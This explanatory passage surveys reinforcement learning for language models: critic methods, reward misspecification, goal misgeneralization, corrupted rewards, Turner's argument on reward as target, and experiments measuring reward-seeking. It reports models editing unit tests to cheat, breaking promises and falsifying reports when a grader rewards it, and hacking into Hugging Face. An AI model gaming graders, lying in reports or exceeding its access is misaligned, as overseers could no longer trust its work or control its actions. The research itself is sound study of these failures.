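If the true chance of success is 0.3, the critic gets the highest average reward by answering 0.3, so this reward trains it to give accurate probabilities. The prompt also includes the policy's size and recent success rate, because a value depends on which policy will finish the answer. GPT-5, a far stronger model, had a mean squared error of 0.129 when simply asked for values, compared with 0.051 for the trained 8-billion-parameter critic.

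These critics improved with size, unlike the ordinary ones. When choosing the best of eight possible next steps, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 20% for an ordinary critic and 12.5% for guessing. These are the average scores over six maths benchmarks after training an 8-billion-parameter policy:

| Method | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| GRPO | 50.22% |
| PPO with an ordinary pretrained critic | 50.39% |
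| GenAC | 51.90% |

The improvement is modest and uneven. GenAC scored nearly five points higher than GRPO on AMC 2023 but a point lower on AIME 2025. Each round of training takes about 2.1 times as much computation as ordinary PPO. Shan and colleagues describe the critic's estimates as a baseline that leaves the training objective unchanged on average, which is true only at λ = 1. At any lower λ, the critic's errors would bias the policy.

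### Reading the value from the model itself

POISE, a method from Choi and colleagues, predicts a language model's chance of success without a separate critic. As the model writes, its layers compute lists of numbers called hidden states, which contain information about how difficult the problem is for the model. POISE applies linear regression to these hidden states and to measures of how uncertain the model was about its tokens. The prediction takes almost no extra compute because the model has already computed the inputs.

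An answer's baseline can't safely be computed from that answer's own hidden states. If the regression predicted correctness perfectly, it would output 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, every advantage would be zero, and the model would learn nothing. POISE therefore has the model write two answers to each prompt and uses the hidden states of each to set the baseline for the other. The two answers are independent given the prompt, so the baseline doesn't bias the update.

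This precaution matters in practice. On maths problems, the average score was 50.1% with it and 40.7% when each answer set its own baseline. PPO with a full-sized critic scored 49.3%. In the main test, Choi and colleagues trained two models on six kinds of task and measured the average over 17 benchmarks:

| Method | Answers per prompt | Qwen3-4B | OLMo-3-7B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DAPO | 8 | 56.75% | 47.96% |
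| The other answer's reward as baseline | 2 | 56.42% | 48.32% |
| POISE | 2 | 58.10% | 49.92% |

With two answers per prompt, even the crude baseline in the second row nearly matched DAPO on one model and beat it on the other, which supports the argument for a wider variety of prompts. Using the predicted baseline instead adds about 1.6 points. But POISE estimates one value per prompt, so it still gives every token in an answer the same credit.

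### Letting the critic replace the verdict

GenAC and POISE both need the verifier's result for every answer. AC2, a method from Wen and colleagues, trains without it on some problems. It cuts an earlier answer at a random point and has the model write 16 continuations from there, each up to 10,000 tokens long, whereas a full answer may take 50,000. The critic estimates the value at the end of each continuation. The advantage is this estimate minus the group's average, so estimates of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 give advantages of −0.2, 0, 0 and 0.2.

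AC2 does this only on problems where the critic has proved accurate. The critic's recent error must be low across all problems and lower still on the problem in question, and the model must have solved that problem at least once. On all other problems, the model finishes its answers and learns from the verdicts. In effect, each problem switches from λ = 1 to λ = 0 when it meets these conditions. The critic is the language model itself, prompted to give a value between 0 and 1, and it is given a correct solution if the model has found one.

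Wen and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on about 5,200 olympiad proof problems and tested it on 60 others. AC2 reached a peak score of 20.57%, compared with 18.50% for GRPO. It passed GRPO's peak after 90 steps instead of 120 and used 2.5 times less computation to generate text. By step 200, AC2 had switched to the critic for about 70% of the sampled problems.

Testing the critic on each problem seems essential. One run skipped this test and trusted the critic on every problem as soon as its overall error was low. The score fell to 13.1% by step 40, while a matching run with the test reached 15.3%. Continuations of 2,000 tokens also did worse, probably because they give the critic less to judge.

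AC2 brings back the bias that λ = 1 avoids. Subtracting the average cancels an error shared by all continuations, but if the critic overrates only those that sound confident, the policy learns to sound confident, and no verdict on those continuations corrects that error. The critic also trains partly on its own estimates, as in DQN. At step 80, its advantages correlated at only 0.39 with those from finished answers, although those are noisy too.

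To limit the damage, the model still finishes its answers on a quarter of the problems that have switched, so the program can keep measuring the critic's error and train the critic on the verifier's verdicts. Without these checks, training was somewhat less stable and peaked at 18.66%. The verdicts also contain errors, because the verifier for these proofs was another language model, which was given no reference solution during training.

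Wen and colleagues believe AC2 is the first method to use λ = 0 in this setting. *Knowing When to Ask* (2026), an earlier paper on models that use tools, had already calculated each segment's advantage as the difference between two critic predictions, so AC2's clearer novelty is that it can stop before the end of the answer. AC2 must use each problem several times to determine whether the critic is accurate on it, and Wen and colleagues leave open how to do this when there is enough data to use every problem only once.

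## Can an agent trained on the true score still learn the wrong goal?

Even with an exact score instead of a fallible verifier, an agent may not do what its designers wanted. The score may be a poor proxy for their aim, or the agent may learn to pursue something else that always accompanied the score in training. A fault between the environment and the agent can also change the score before the agent receives it.

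### An exact score for the wrong thing

In 2016, researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. People play it to finish the race, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It kept catching fire, crashing into other boats and going the wrong way, yet its average score was about 20% higher than that of human players.

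The agent's value estimates could have been perfectly accurate. Suppose circling earns a point every 10 decisions and racing earns one every 20. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, and counting from the moment a point is scored, endless circling is worth 1/(1 − 0.99¹⁰) = 10.5 and endless racing is worth 1/(1 − 0.99²⁰) = 5.5. A network that outputs these values has no error to correct. Further training would only make the agent circle more reliably, so fixing the behavior requires a different reward.

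Patryk Chrabaszcz, Ilya Loshchilov and Frank Hutter reported a stranger case in 2018, from the Atari game Q\*bert, where the player hops around a pyramid of cubes. One of their agents finished the first level and then hopped about, apparently at random. For reasons the researchers didn't know, the game didn't move on to the second level, the cubes began to blink, and the score climbed to nearly a million. The human expert in the first DQN paper scored 18,900.

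Whether the agent failed depends on the experiment's aim. If the aim was the highest possible score, the agent did very well, but it didn't learn to play the later levels. It was trained with an evolution strategy, which makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards the versions that score well. This method uses the total score of each game and no value estimates, so an agent can exploit a score without predicting reward.

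### A coin that was always by the wall

CoinRun is a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points and ends the episode, and nothing else earns a reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent often missed the coin and ran on to the end of the level.

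This failure is called goal misgeneralization. The agent could still get through unfamiliar levels, but it used that skill to reach the wrong place. With ordinary overfitting, it would have played badly on those levels. The reward also matched what the designers wanted, since the agent received it only for getting the coin.

The same ambiguity affects value networks. Suppose γ = 0.999 and the agent is 200 steps from the coin, so the correct value is 10 × 0.999²⁰⁰ = 8.2. In training the wall is also 200 steps away, so a network that measures distance to the wall and one that measures distance to the coin both predict 8.2. Both have zero TD error on every training transition. If a test level puts the coin 50 steps away and leaves the wall where it was, the wall-based network still predicts 8.2, while the coin-based network predicts the correct value, 9.5. If the agent passes the coin, the wall-based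 value keeps rising towards 10, even though the agent would have to go back to get any reward.

More varied training helps because the coin is no longer always next to the wall. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents, varying how often the coin was placed at random, and found that agents ignored the coin less often when it had moved more often in training. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, reproduced the failure and found that a small change removed it. Agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level learned to collect coins anywhere in the level.

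That fix requires a designer who already suspects which feature the agent has learned to pursue. *CoinRun* (2023) tried a method that needs no new rewards. Its agent trained on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then continued to learn on levels with the coin elsewhere, where it received no reward information. The paper reports that the agent generalized to the correct goal. Continued training with the reward switched on would also expose the mistake, because an agent that expects a reward of 10 at the wall and gets nothing has a large TD error.

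Knowing in advance which of several possible goals an agent will learn would be useful. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on over 100 different sequences of one or more tasks and tested them in more than 250 unfamiliar environments. They found that salient features drive generalization. In CoinRun, a large wall at the end of every level may be easier for a network to detect than a small coin.

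### When the reward channel misreports

A robot's sensor might stick at its maximum reading when the robot faces a bright lamp. If the reading is the reward, Q-learning will correctly give a high value to facing the lamp, even if doing so achieves nothing. As with a reward model's errors, trying the action again only confirms the estimate.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, extend the Markov decision process to distinguish the true reward from the reward the agent observes, which sensor errors or software bugs may have raised or lowered. They show that traditional reinforcement learning does badly in this setting, even under strong simplifying assumptions and even when the agent tries to compensate for possible corruption.

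If nothing limits how the observed reward can be corrupted, an agent can't tell from it which behavior is best. Suppose an agent spends 100 steps in either of two rooms, where the observed reward is 0.9 per step on the left and 0.2 on the right. These readings may be accurate, or they may be reversed, so that each true reward is 1 minus the reading and the left room is worth 0.1 and the right room 0.8. The agent sees the same numbers in both cases and therefore behaves the same way. If it stays on the left, it earns the most true reward possible when the readings are accurate, but 70 less than the most possible when they are reversed. If it stays on the right, it falls 70 short when the readings are accurate instead.

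The general version takes one line of algebra. Let M and m be the highest and lowest observed totals that any policy could collect in T steps, with every reward between 0 and 1, and let G be what the agent's policy collects. With accurate readings, the agent falls short of the best policy by M − G. With reversed readings, its true total is T − G and the best possible is T − m, so it falls short by G − m. The sum is

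(M − G) + (G − m) = M − m

for every policy. At least one of the two losses is therefore (M − m)/2 or more, which is half of what the worst possible policy would lose. No amount of experience improves on this, because the observations are identical in both cases.

An agent can do better only if it has other information or the corruption is limited, and Everitt and colleagues investigate both cases. When the corruption comes from systematic sensor errors, richer data can sometimes solve the problem completely. One source of such data is inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward from the behaviour of someone pursuing it. If a person never stops to face the lamp, that is evidence that the lamp's reading is wrong.

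Their other approach adds randomness so that the agent optimizes less hard. For example, suppose 10 states have a broken sensor that reads 1 and a true reward of 0, while 100 states have a working sensor that reads 0.9 and a true reward of 0.9. An agent that seeks the highest reading always ends up in a broken state. An agent that picks at random among states reading at least 0.9 lands in a working state 91% of the time and gets an average true reward of 0.82. This helps only if broken states are rare among those with high readings, and Everitt and colleagues claim only partial success under some assumptions.

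### Turner's argument that agents don't aim at reward

The AI safety researcher Alex Turner disputes the impression that an agent that faces the lamp, or circles in a lagoon, wants reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), he argues that reinforcement learning usually won't produce "reward optimizers", which he defines as agents that reliably choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward. Many people had assumed that reinforcement learning produces such agents by definition.

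In a policy-gradient method, the reward affects the advantage and so determines how strongly an update favours an action, but the policy need not receive the reward as an input or represent it anywhere. Turner suggests replacing the word "reward" with "cognition-updater", because it reinforces whatever computations produced the action. This description of the update is hard to dispute, but it does not specify what those computations are.

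Turner next assumes that an update mostly strengthens thoughts the agent already has. Suppose a person presses a button to reward a robot for putting rubbish in a bin. The robot is recognizing rubbish and steering towards the bin when the reward arrives, so the reward strengthens those computations. The robot has had no thoughts about the button for the reward to strengthen. By the time it is clever enough to understand the button, it already cares about tidying. It then has a reason not to press the button, because it can foresee that doing so would change what it cares about and leave the rubbish on the floor.

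This premise is much weaker for language models. Their pretraining text discusses reward, graders and reinforcement learning, so thoughts about reward may be present from the first reinforcement learning update. Turner wrote in the 2022 essay that he had not yet analysed how starting from a pretrained language model changes the initial computations, and he has since dropped this part of the argument.

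Turner argues that selecting for agents that get a lot of reward need not produce agents that pursue reward, because training selects just as strongly for anything that always goes with reward. If the goal is the only red object in every training level, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red objects. In CoinRun, the feature that went with reward was a wall. Turner adds that evolution selected animals for passing on their genes without producing animals that care about their genes above all else.

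The reply works only as long as getting reward and doing the task require the same behaviour. When a test suite has gaps, a model that works out what the tests check will get more reward than one that just tries to write correct code, so selection will favour the first. Turner also concedes that training on a broad range of tasks could reinforce thoughts about reward, because those thoughts would be useful in every task, whereas thoughts about tidying are useful only when there is rubbish to clear up.

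Finally, the essay discusses the proofs that some algorithms converge to the policy with the highest return. These proofs hold only if the learner tries every action, which no sensible agent in the real world would do. If the proofs applied to people, Turner writes, a sufficiently rewarding drug on the other side of the world would eventually draw everyone to it.

### Agents that predict reward and act on it

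In 2023 Turner added a note limiting the essay to policy-gradient methods that don't learn a model of the environment, so it doesn't claim to cover DQN and other agents that choose actions by predicted reward. *When is reward ever the optimization target* (2024), a question posted on the forum LessWrong, mentions that the writer gwern had disagreed with Turner, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms.

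Now suppose the tidying robot uses Q-learning with γ = 0.9. Tidying earns 1 point every five steps, and the robot can also reach the reward button, which gives 1 point per press. Tidying is worth 1/(1 − 0.9⁵) = 2.44 at the moment of a success, and pressing the button forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. The robot's estimate for the button starts at zero, so it presses only when its ε-greedy policy makes it act at random. The first target for a press is 1 + 0.9 × 2.44 = 3.2, which assumes the robot goes back to tidying afterwards. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate passes 2.44 after 14 accidental presses. Pressing then becomes the greedy action, and its estimate rises towards 10.

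By Turner's definition, this robot is a reward optimizer. It didn't need to think about reward first, because the programmer made it choose actions by predicting reward. A policy-gradient robot that pressed the button by accident would also become more likely to press it again. Turner accepts this and advises keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do. But a policy that has settled firmly on tidying may never press the button, while ε-greedy exploration keeps trying every available action.

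Learning to predict reward doesn't make an agent pursue reward everywhere, though. A reward the agent has never encountered doesn't influence its behavior, as with DQN in Montezuma's Revenge. In an unfamiliar level, the agent maximizes its estimate of reward, which may depend on a wall instead of a coin. And if someone disconnects the reward after training, a DQN agent with fixed weights keeps playing exactly as before. So a value-based agent pursues reward in situations like those it trained on, but elsewhere it pursues whatever its network learned to predict reward from.

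The question is harder to answer for language models. Most of their reinforcement learning uses policy gradients, so the algorithm doesn't make them choose words based on predicted reward. But they can reason about a grader while writing an answer.

### Seeking reward and hacking it

*Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) distinguishes reward-hacking from reward-seeking, which people often confuse. Reward-hacking means taking actions that earn high reward but that the designers didn't intend. Reward-seeking means reasoning about what would earn high reward and acting accordingly. The circling boat hacks its reward without seeking it, since it has no concept of reward. A model can also seek reward without hacking it. For example, it might decide against faking its way past some unit tests because it concludes that a grader would probably notice, and its code would then look the same as that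 of a model that never considered cheating.

Meinke worries about what the cautious model does when it believes that nobody is checking, or that the checker is easy to fool. Meinke's example is an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Training had surely never rewarded that particular act, so Meinke attributes it to a general pursuit of high scores. However, observers can't identify a model's motive from its behaviour alone, because different motives can lead to the same action.

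### Changing what a model believes about its grader

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, made two copies of a model and trained each on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy learned that the grader prefers one style of Python code and that users prefer the opposite. The other copy learned the reverse. The documents describe only preferences and never show an AI acting on them, so a model can't just imitate what it has read.

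The grader and the user need to have opposing preferences. In early trials, the documents described only one party's preference, and models inferred that everyone else shared it, so a model that adopted the grader's style might have been trying to please its users.

The researchers measure the difference between the copies in log-odds. If R₁ is the rate of some behaviour when the grader favours it and R₂ the rate when the grader opposes it, the gap is

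ln( R₁/(1 − R₁) ) − ln( R₂/(1 − R₂) )

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. Højmark and colleagues first checked the method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the user and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method identified the right party in most tests. However, the version trained to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers attributed this to weak training.

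They then applied the method to four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of OpenAI's o3 that developed its capabilities without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or EU law. Their choices changed little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The rise was clear on two of the four main tests, but results on the other two were mixed.

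Quotation marks and loops are matters of taste, so another experiment used honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and then needed that tool to finish its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
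| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.75 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late checkpoint behaved honestly when it believed the grader rewarded honesty, and rarely otherwise. The pattern was similar in a test where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, supplied two models that had learned to cheat by editing the unit tests when it trained them on coding problems. The invented documents never mentioned this trick. When choosing between two ways of writing a list, the ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, and the version that cheated shifted by 86. Kimi K2.5, another open model, shifted by 2 points before the training and 15 after.

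### What the experiment can't settle

Højmark and colleagues found a rise in one training run of one family of models, mostly on short programming tasks. They had to adjust the documents and the training recipe a good deal before the method worked reliably, so a negative result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or that the recipe doesn't suit it. Training on the documents might also change a model in unintended ways.

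In December, vigji's course project, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), repeated the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after its training on checkable answers, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too different from o3's to produce it, but the original paper's warning about negative results applies here too.

The findings also don't directly refute Turner, who uses "reward optimizer" to mean a model that wants the reward signal itself. A model that uses single quotation marks because the grader likes them may instead be treating the grader as an authority to obey. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, and Meinke sometimes prefers the term "grader-sycophancy" for this reason. Still, the o3 results fit poorly with the view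 that training leaves a model caring mainly about its tasks, because later checkpoints followed the grader's code style preferences more closely even though style has no bearing on whether a program works.

### Why training might favour reward-seeking

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, examines why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. It introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring the training pressures behind such changes, and tests it on several models and training set-ups. The framework predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

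*Physics of RL* (2026) had reached a similar conclusion with a toy model. In that setting, the less likely a model is to reason about reward at the start, the more varied its training must be for reward-seeking to become dominant, but sufficiently varied training always makes it dominant.

A simpler calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose a model can succeed in each environment either through a habit that works only there or by working out what the grader rewards. Each habit starts with 100 times the weight of reasoning about the grader, and each update multiplies the weight of both strategies that work in the current environment by 1.1. After 100 updates in a single environment, the habit still has 100 times the weight. If the same 100 updates are spread evenly over ten environments, each habit grows by a factor of only 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, while reasoning about the grader grows by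 a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or about 13,800. Reasoning about the grader then has about 53 times the weight of each habit.

Neither the prediction nor this calculation singles out reward-seeking, because trying to do what the user asked is also useful everywhere. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that several motives close to reward-seeking are at least as plausible and carry different risks. Training favors whichever of two equally general strategies earns more reward. If a flawed grader lets grader-following grow by a factor of 1.1 per update and honest effort by 1.09, grader-following gains a lead of only 2.5 to 1 after 100 updates, but more than 9,000 to 1 after 1,000.
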